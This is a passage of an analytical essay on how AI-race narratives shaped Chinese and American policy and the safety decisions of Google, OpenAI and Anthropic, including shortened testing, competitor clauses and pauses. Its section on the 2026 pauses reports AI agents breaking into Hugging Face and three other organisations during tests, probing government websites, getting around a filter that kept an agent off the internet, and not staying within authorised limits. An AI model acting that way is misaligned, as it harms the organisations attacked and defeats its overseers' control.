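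The match more likely raised AI's priority in government policy. In 2015, AI was one topic within a policy about the internet. By the summer of 2017, it had a megaproject and its own State Council plan with a 13-year horizon. Something persuaded senior politicians to give it more attention, and a program that beat one of the world's best Go players illustrated AI's progress better than a chart of falling error rates.

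Deng's article shows how people who already wanted a national programme could use AlphaGo's victory, an event that every official had heard of. He opened with the victory, warned that competition between countries was growing, and asked the government for a single national design for AI. He wanted China to build its own versions of the Pentagon's DARPA (formerly ARPA) and the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. He wrote that China and the developed countries had started from roughly the same point in about 2013, that China had not fallen a generation behind, and that it had a short window in which it might overtake them.

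This kind of influence is real but limited. Without the Seoul match, China would probably still have issued a national AI plan by 2018 or so, though perhaps with less money, or under a ministry instead of the State Council. Nobody can say how much the match added. Official accounts cannot settle the question, because the government had just blocked live video of the Wuzhen match and had little reason to credit Google with influencing its industrial policy. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, a deputy science minister, explained the plan as a step in China's strategy of growth through innovation.

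The Wuzhen match became part of the story mainly because it took place shortly before the plan came out. A Chinese champion's defeat followed by a national plan was a more compelling story than one about a committee meeting in September 2016. People therefore used the matches to explain the plan afterwards, however much or little the matches had contributed to it.

### How Washington read the plan

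American alarm about Chinese AI predated the plan. On the last day of the Wuzhen match, *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* (Mozur and Markoff, 2017) reported that experts widely believed China was only a step behind the United States. The Defense Department had found that Chinese investors were putting money into American AI companies whose work might be useful to the military. The department's strategy for staying ahead of rivals dated from 2014. Chinese officers studied it, and Ding writes that China's armed forces responded by investing more in AI.

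The plan gave Americans an official text with dates in it. The South China Morning Post's headline, *World dominance in three steps*, made it sound like a plan of conquest, although the article was largely about economic growth and cited a forecast that AI-related industries could provide up to 26% of China's GDP by 2030. Rogier Creemers and colleagues, who had translated the plan, immediately warned against seeing it as a "Chinese ploy for world domination". Creemers also wrote that the plan was not a moonshot, because it had no single clear objective and resembled a long wish list, but he expected China to put considerable resources into it.

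The warning had less influence than the dates. At a conference in November 2017, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. He treated the State Council's targets as a forecast. Allen endorsed Schmidt's concern and wrote that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025, five years earlier than the plan's actual goal of 2030. The plan's target for 2025 was a leading position in only some technologies and applications.

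Allen then used the Go story to argue that America was losing its lead in AI. He wanted a surge of attention and money like the one that followed Sputnik, at a time when the Trump administration was proposing to cut the National Science Foundation's AI budget by 10%. He worried that the United States would act too late if it waited for its own Sputnik moment. He cited China, which had reacted to the victory of AlphaGo, an American company's program, as a country that had understood in time.

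Ding's figures, however, put China well behind the United States. He combined measures of chips, data, research and the AI industry into an index of each country's share of the world's AI potential. The United States scored 33 and China 17. China led only in data, which would have needed more than four times the weight of each other factor for the two countries to score equally. Ding called the index a first attempt and trusted the relative sizes of the scores more than the exact numbers. Schmidt was worried about how fast China was catching up, which the index could not show because it measured potential at only one moment.

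In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it and the president, and Schmidt became its chairman. The same law gave the government wider powers to review foreign investment in American technology companies. Creemers and colleagues had described a debate about such powers a year earlier, so China's plan strengthened a policy already under discussion. In February 2019 President Trump issued an executive order on American leadership in AI, which directed agencies to prioritize AI research but provided no new money.

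The commission published its final report in March 2021. It wrote that it took seriously China's ambition to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade, which is the goal of the 2017 plan. It urged the government to win the technology competition and to raise spending on AI research outside defence to $32 billion a year by 2026.

The commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would obey one. But it also recommended better testing of military AI. Fear of China made some kinds of agreement seem more urgent to the commissioners, who called for talks with both countries about the risks of AI in a crisis and a shared commitment that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

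In 2023 Suleyman wrote in *The Coming Wave* that declaring an arms race was no longer a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the prophecy had come true. But in 2017 the belief in an arms race was exaggerated but not false. China did want to lead in AI, and the United States had been trying to keep its military lead since before AlphaGo existed. Each government had some reason to worry about the other's plans, as in a security dilemma. The Go story made the Chinese plan look like a sudden response to defeat, although China had been preparing much of it for years.

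## Google, OpenAI and the effect of rivals' releases on safety work

China's leaders took a year to turn a proposal into a national AI plan, but an AI company can respond to a rival's release within weeks, and it could shorten its safety tests to save time. Google and OpenAI have each declared a "code red", an internal emergency, over a product the other had released. Their actions afterward are some of the most direct evidence on whether one company's demonstration makes another less careful.

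### Google's code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that the chatbot had caused a code red at Google. They had obtained a memo and an audio recording showing that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was upending the work of many teams to respond. According to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*, Pichai also called in the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for several meetings.

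Google had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network that ChatGPT uses. But Google had not put LaMDA into its main products. Employees explained in Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) that the company had been wary of the technology's power and of the ethical problems it would bring to search. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) reports that Google's executives remained cautious in public about adding AI features even during the December alarm. ChatGPT therefore changed Google's willingness to release a chatbot more than its ability to build one.

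Google also had a lot of money at stake. Search advertising brought in about $162 billion of its parent company Alphabet's $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Amr Awadallah, who runs a startup that builds similar technology, told Grant and Metz that people who get a perfect answer have no reason to click on an advertisement.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, held an event to show a version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said there that "the race starts today". In an interview with The Verge, he said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Nadella was deliberately describing the competition as a race, to provoke Google and win attention for a search engine that few people used.

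Bard's first demonstration, in an advertisement, included the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had taken them in 2004. After Reuters reported the error on 8 February, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

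Within ten days of the event, Microsoft's chatbot had threatened one user and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. That April the newspaper reported an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, argued that the first company to offer a new kind of product wins in the long term simply because it started first, so it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that Microsoft could fix later. The email is a rare example of someone inside a company using the idea of a race with a winner as a reason to postpone precautions.

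### What Google's employees objected to

Google asked its employees to try Bard before launching it. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers and saw internal messages about the results. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third found that its advice on scuba diving could kill someone. 9to5Google quotes a message in which an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

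Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance group, had overruled members of her team who concluded in a risk assessment that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards and warnings. According to The Internet Patrol's summary of the Bloomberg article, Google had also told the people responsible for ethics not to get in the way of the new AI tools.

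Some other employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks were adequate and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots, as InsideHook noted. Eighteen people are a tiny part of a company of about 190,000, and employees who talk to reporters are usually the unhappy ones. The faults the critics found were common to every chatbot of the time, including ChatGPT.

Even so, this is better evidence for the claim than anything in the Go story. Google had held back the technology partly for safety reasons, but released it within four months of a rival's demonstration, over a written objection from its own reviewers. The harm was modest because Bard could mislead people by inventing facts but could not have run a cyberattack. The episode shows how a company makes such a decision under pressure, though we can't tell from it whether the company would do the same with a much more dangerous system.

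### OpenAI's code red

Three years later OpenAI faced similar pressure from Google. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it topped several public rankings. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent his staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He told them to delay other projects, including advertising and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

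OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, ten days after Altman's memo. Goldman (2025) reports that Altman had already promised in the memo to release a new reasoning model the following week, and claimed that it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that customers such as Zoom and Shopify had been trying GPT-5.2 for "several weeks", so OpenAI must have finished the model before the memo rather than building it in ten days out of fear.

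OpenAI probably did move the release date. The Verge, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and brought it forward to the 9th, according to Sun (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI often moves its dates and a company can hurry for several reasons at once. The code red seems to have brought the release forward by two or three weeks at most.

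| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's release | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 |
| Code red | December 2022 | 1 December 2025 |
| Company's own release | Bard, 21 March 2023 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 |
| Time between the releases | 111 days | 23 days |
| Known objections | Reviewers thought Bard could cause harm | Some employees wanted more time to improve the model |

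The objections at OpenAI are harder to interpret than those at Google. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees reportedly asked for a later release so that they could improve the model. They may have been worried about safety, or about wrong answers and slow responses. Simo said that GPT-5.2 was safer than earlier models in almost every respect and that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety procedures. That is the company's own assurance, but nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI cut a safety test for GPT-5.2. The trial by customers isn't evidence either way, because they were checking how well the model did their work.

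The code red may even have reduced one kind of risk, since it delayed work on agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions.

Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. The missile gap was a far larger mistake of the same kind. In both cases people saw a rival's success and overestimated how much it would hurt them, but OpenAI could correct its estimate within weeks because it could see how many people were still using its product.

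### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Two earlier releases provide better evidence about testing. OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and had invited employees to a launch party before the tests were done. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had chosen the date to get ahead of Google. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

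The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days to evaluate its most powerful models, down from months. The report drew on interviews with eight people who knew about the testing. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for a new model called o3. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. METR, which measures what AI models can do, wrote in its evaluation of o3 that it had had relatively little time.

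OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the newspaper's article, it explained more fully in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on risks that could kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI wrote that new training methods allowed it to release better models more often. It would therefore run automated tests on every model the policy covered, and use slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model, to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

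If that works, a shorter test is not necessarily worse. Researchers can use a program to ask a model ten thousand questions about viruses overnight, and repeating a six-month investigation for a slightly improved model would waste time. But some tests take time however many computers a company has. Researchers have to put beginners in a laboratory to find out whether a model helps them do dangerous biology. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, supported such a study, but more powerful models were available by the time it was finished. Anthropic's models also passed most of the quick automated tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either.

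The reports of shorter tests fit the race model's prediction that companies give up safety for speed when their rivals are close. Their obvious weakness is that almost all the people quoted are anonymous and outsiders can't compare the tests themselves. The GPT-4o case is the most informative because the deadline was based on a rival's schedule, and nothing about the model or the tests made 13 May a better date than a month later.

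### OpenAI's clause about competitors

The same framework contains a rule about what OpenAI may do if a competitor is careless. It applies when another company releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. High capability includes, for example, giving someone with basic scientific training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. After rigorously confirming that this has happened, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, provided that it

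- judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards protect the world less once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. A terrorist whom ChatGPT refuses to help could use a competitor's model instead. This argument has some force, because if that model is just as capable, free and easy to use, OpenAI's refusals may prevent very little harm while driving away biologists with honest questions.

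The argument is weaker when the two models differ. Many would-be attackers are not very competent, and some would give up if the most popular product refused to help them. The competitor might also withdraw or fix its model a month later, after OpenAI had already weakened its own. Much therefore depends on the word "meaningfully", which OpenAI does not define and applies by its own judgment. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

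OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above the competitor's level does little to limit how far it can lower them if the competitor has hardly any. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires an 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with a 2. OpenAI could go down to 3 and still meet the third condition, and only the first condition would stop it. If several companies adopted the same clause, the least careful one would influence the standards of all the others.

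OpenAI would at least have to announce publicly that it was using the clause. That makes a written rule better than an unwritten habit, because a company with no written rule could make the same decision quietly, under pressure, a week before a launch.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy with a stricter promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

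Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy describes a "collective action problem": if one careful developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

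The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors are doing and apply to models capable enough to dramatically speed up AI research itself.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly has a significant lead | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| All the leading competitors clearly have strong safety measures | To delay until its own are at least as good |
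| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and a competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's own list, but it follows from the others. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, this situation is dangerous because a front runner with a tiny lead can take very few safety precautions without losing it. Anthropic has therefore promised caution where the model suggests that caution would hardly affect its position in the race, and has kept its options open where caution would set it back. An honest company might well do this, because a promise it expects to break is worth little. But it means that the policy gives outsiders the least assurance when the race is close, which is when they would most want it.

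Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, had "not yet arisen". It changed the rule because it thought this likely enough to prepare for. As in a security dilemma, Anthropic acted on a belief about how rivals would behave in future, without any rival's release forcing the change.

Anthropic's announcement gave other reasons besides fear of competitors. The company had hoped that its thresholds would produce agreement about when a model had become dangerous, but the tests were too ambiguous to convince anyone. Some of the strictest safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve. The research organisation RAND has called the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model "currently not possible". Governments had moved slowly too, and Anthropic wrote that the political climate had shifted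 towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth".

The earlier pledge was also less strict than its reputation suggests. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Anthropic has since moved slightly back toward that pledge. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that the company may pause in other situations too, though Anthropic called this change mostly a clarification. Version 3.4 (2026) says the company will "strongly consider" doing so.

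Competition had also spread precautions. According to Anthropic, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies copied its use of classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous questions and answers about biological weapons. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". A company that wants to look as responsible as its rival may adopt a safeguard it would otherwise have put off, particularly if it is cheap. Anthropic found that the stronger protections it introduced in May 2025 came at a reasonable cost. Rivals are less likely to copy a safeguard that would delay their next model by six months.

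### The pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026 both companies stopped some of their work, although competition had not eased. The first pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

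OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This method trains models by rewarding successful attempts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted hacking tests with outside partners and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

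These pauses were real but short. On 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which it had just classified as its first model with Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's own rules had probably encouraged it to pause. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it had specified strong enough safeguards, and Reuters reported that by 7 August the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level.

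OpenAI's September pause went further. On 20 September an agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet, then put questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that training run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

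A few days later OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release it anyway, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In December 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had brought a release forward in response to a rival's successful model.

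The difference is probably that no one at OpenAI had reported a disaster with GPT-5.2, whereas by late September 2026 the company's own agents had attacked another company. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new laws, and a senator had already opened an investigation into the first. Commercial interest can therefore favour caution once an accident has made the risk visible. It protects less reliably against a risk that has not yet caused damage, and if the first accident were fatal, the lesson would come too late.

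Other circumstances made it easier to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic had accidents in the same summer, so neither was paused while the other advanced, and in September the heads of both companies were publicly calling for a slower pace. Outsiders know about the pauses mainly from the companies themselves. But the pauses refute the strongest version of the argument for haste, that no company can ever stop while its competitors continue.

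### Whether commercial pressure is enough

Commercial pressure explains most of what happened in both code reds. Google feared losing advertising business and OpenAI feared losing users, and neither fear depended on talk of a race. Google would almost certainly have released a chatbot in 2023 even if Nadella had said nothing, since it had declared its code red weeks before he spoke.

How much safety a company gives up under commercial pressure depends partly on what its managers think a delay will cost, and race framing affects their estimate. Suppose a company expects to earn $100 billion from a new market, and a month of extra testing would cost it 1% of that, or $1 billion. If its managers come to believe there is a 10% chance that the first company will take the whole market and leave the others with nothing, the expected cost of the month rises to $10.9 billion, even though the customers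 and the product haven't changed. That figure is 10% of $100 billion plus 90% of $1 billion.

Schillace's email stated this belief without qualification, but later events have given it little support. Bing was the first major search engine to add a chatbot of this kind, but its share of the search market hardly changed over the following year. Google started late, embarrassed itself with Bard, and by November 2025 had a model good enough to alarm OpenAI. ChatGPT did keep most of the advantage it gained by being early, so being first helped, but a few more weeks of testing would probably not have decided the outcome for either company.

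Talk of an AI race may matter more outside the companies than inside them. Drug manufacturers also compete for enormous markets, and each loses sales for every month its product is late. They still complete their clinical trials, because regulators will not approve a drug without them, and a rival's success does not shorten the required trials. AI companies have mostly set their own tests and deadlines, so competition can weaken these. In its announcement, Anthropic cited a political climate that favoured competitiveness as one of its reasons for giving up its pledge. Companies and investors had helped create that climate by warning legislators that safety rules would let China win.

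## DeepSeek R1 and whether China is racing

The warning that China might win the AI race became much easier to believe in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, China, released a model called R1 that roughly matched the best reasoning model OpenAI was then selling. Within a week, a leading American investor called it a Sputnik moment. American politicians spent much of that year making and repealing AI policy, citing a race with China as the reason. This section examines whether R1 caused those policies and, separately, whether China was in the race that the politicians described.

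### What R1 showed about cost and capability

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, described its method in a paper, and let anyone download and adapt the model. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on a hard American mathematics contest for school students, compared with 79.2% for o1, while o1 led on graduate-level science questions by 75.7% to 71.5%. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) of R1's output, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1's.

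Much of the alarm came from a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure was for V3, an earlier model that DeepSeek had released in December and then trained further to make R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of computing time on Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. DeepSeek stated that this left out its earlier research and experiments. It also left out the price of buying the chips, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported that training V3 further to make R1 had cost only $294,000. The last stages of the work were cheap, but building R1 from scratch would have cost more than $6 million.

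Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in late January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly what he would have expected, because the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling for years. He still concluded, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". People who were shocked by R1 drew the same lesson from it, but Amodei had argued for staying ahead of China before it came out.

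The comparison with Sputnik is also flawed, because the Soviet government built the rocket that launched Sputnik, whereas a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek. R1 was therefore poor evidence of what the Chinese government intended, though it was good evidence of what Chinese engineers could do.

OpenAI's release of o1 may even have helped DeepSeek produce R1. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point out that researchers had long speculated about whether a model would improve if it spent more time working on each answer. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but o1 showed competitors that the approach worked, so they could pursue it with more confidence. R1 followed four months later. DeepSeek had shown a preview in November, only two months after o1, so its researchers had probably started on similar ideas already. But if Arbel and Tokson are even partly right,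 a country that hurries to stay ahead may help its competitor catch up, because a milestone demonstration can speed up a rival by showing it where to look, even if it doesn't frighten the rival.

### The alarm in America

On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could train a good model so cheaply, companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. They were wrong about demand, and by July Nvidia had become the first company worth $4 trillion.

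President Trump said that evening that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", though he also welcomed the idea of building AI for less money. Democrats were also alarmed. Arbel and Tokson quote Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, as warning that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere".

Sam Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini. But Altman had said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so the date isn't evidence that OpenAI hurried. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" where engineers analyzed DeepSeek's techniques. Meta was responding to a competitor's success, which gave it reason to act even without talk of a race between countries.

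### What Washington did, and what it had already begun

| Date in 2025 | American step | Did it predate R1? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes President Biden's executive order on AI, which made companies report safety tests | Yes. Republicans had promised this in July 2024 |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, at the White House | Yes. Building work had already started in Texas |
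| 23 January | Trump orders officials to remove barriers to AI and to write an action plan within 180 days | Almost certainly. He signed the order before the alarm began |
| From late January | Congressmen propose bills against Chinese AI, and several agencies and states ban DeepSeek from official devices | No |
| April | The government requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Partly. Officials had discussed it under Biden |
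| May | The government drops Biden's "diffusion rule", which limited chip sales to most countries | Partly. Chip companies had opposed the rule since Biden issued it, a week before R1 |
| May to July | Republicans propose a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate rejects it by 99 votes to 1 | Partly. The ban was new, but companies had used the same argument against California's bill in 2024 |
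| 23 July | The White House publishes *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* | Yes, in that Trump had ordered it on 23 January |

Only the measures against DeepSeek itself clearly began with R1. R1 may also have sped up the restriction on the H20, since DeepSeek had shown how much a Chinese company could do with chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier American rules. But Trump reversed that restriction in July. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) says the reversal annoyed national security experts in Washington. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that the administration planned to take 15% of the revenue from the sales. A government that believed it was in a race for its survival would be unlikely to sell its opponent chips in return for a share of the revenue.

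R1 gave officials a better way to defend the removal of a safety requirement, but it did not cause the removal. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the president "was right to rescind the Biden EO", according to Transformer. Trump had revoked that order, and the safety requirement with it, on the day DeepSeek released R1, so he cannot have been responding to the alarm over the model.

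Even the most dramatic American proposal came before R1. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). According to Transformer, senior officials under Biden had come to believe that AGI might be near and that whoever reached it first would keep a lasting advantage. Axios reporters who interviewed them in January 2025 wrote that every background conversation returned to the subject of China.

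### What the Action Plan meant by winning

The Trump administration changed what it meant to win the AI race. Officials wrote in the opening lines of the Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, had called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", from chips to software.

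This is a contest for market share, which continues as long as customers keep buying, and a country can hold 60% of the market without eliminating a rival that holds 30%. Yet the officials described it as a contest that ends. They compared it to the race to the moon, which the United States had won, and treated winning as imperative.

The plan's effect on safety was mixed. Officials wanted to cut regulation, discourage states from passing AI laws and speed up the government's purchases of AI, especially for the military. They also wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. But they also recommended research into how AI models work and how to control them, tests of the most capable models for threats to national security, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. R1 probably explains two other recommendations, to support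 American models that anyone can download and to examine Chinese models.

Cooperation had begun to weaken before R1 and kept weakening afterward. The United States and its partners had left Chinese institutions out of their network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, though China signed it. That spring the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, count the blacklisting and the exclusion from the network among the obstacles to cooperation on safety. The dates make it hard to blame R1 for either.

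### Beijing's response

On the day DeepSeek released R1, before it caused panic abroad, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting where China's premier, Li Qiang, asked experts and business leaders for advice. Four weeks later, Liang joined the heads of much larger companies at a meeting with President Xi Jinping. Local governments, hospitals and state-owned companies hurried to install DeepSeek's models.

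*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites reports that the Chinese government also warned the country's leading AI researchers and executives not to travel to the United States, where they might reveal secrets or be detained as bargaining chips. A race would produce this sort of secrecy, but DeepSeek kept publishing its models, and the government kept supporting companies that did so.

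*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also reports a Chinese government investment of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in AI and robotics. The figure comes from a plan by the state-owned Bank of China to provide finance over five years. Much of it would be loans to companies throughout the industry, so it isn't directly comparable with what an American company spends on a data centre. The bank announced the plan in the same month as R1, too soon for R1 to have been the cause.

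Beijing's main policy was to get more people to use AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the government "doubled down" on this after Chinese companies, including DeepSeek with V3, caught up with Western models in 2024. It did so through AI+, an initiative to bring AI into industry, science and public services. Li Qiang had announced AI+ in March 2024, so it too predates R1. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet these targets without building anything close to AGI.

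In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that China should concentrate on applications and rely on itself for chips and basic software. Officials pursued that self-reliance in the summer by summoning Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a hidden way to track or disable them. Nvidia denied it. University of Technology Sydney (2025) expected the government to restrict official purchases of the chips and push harder for Chinese ones, partly for an advantage in trade talks.

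Beijing discouraged companies from using the best chips available, which counts against the idea that it was racing to AGI. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would buy every good chip it could get. Beijing instead accepted slower progress in exchange for later independence, a sensible choice for a government that expects a long competition.

On 26 July, three days after the White House published its plan, Li Qiang presented China's action plan for the global governance of AI and called for international standards. In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, Hine interpreted China's plan as a challenge to the United States to take part in global governance or look obstructive. She doubted that the Trump administration would agree to serious talks.

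### Who tells the story, and what they want

Ó hÉigeartaigh sets out the case against the race narrative in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, an essay published in 2025 and later as a book chapter. He argues against the strong version of the narrative, in which the winner of a race to superintelligence gains lasting dominance. According to the essay, this version assumes that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep its advantage permanently. He accepts that such a point may exist but denies that China is acting as though it were trying to reach it first. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

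He also worries about what happens when decision-makers disagree over how powerful AI will become. Nuclear deterrence worked, to the extent that it did, because both sides had a similar idea of what the bombs would do. If some officials in each country expect superintelligence and others expect only modest improvements in software, neither government can easily predict what the other would fight to prevent.

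In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim posted *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of who had used the race story. Liu's article in Transformer draws heavily on it. She compares what companies and investors said about China, in advertisements, essays, testimony to Congress and submissions to government, with the policies they wanted and the money they received.

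| Who | Claim about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 2018 | Restricting facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors | Less regulation, after a scandal over users' data |
| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | More military spending on AI, which his company sold |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 30 mentions of China in its proposals for the Action Plan | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
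| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first | Tighter limits on chip sales |
| Nvidia | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Looser limits on chip sales |

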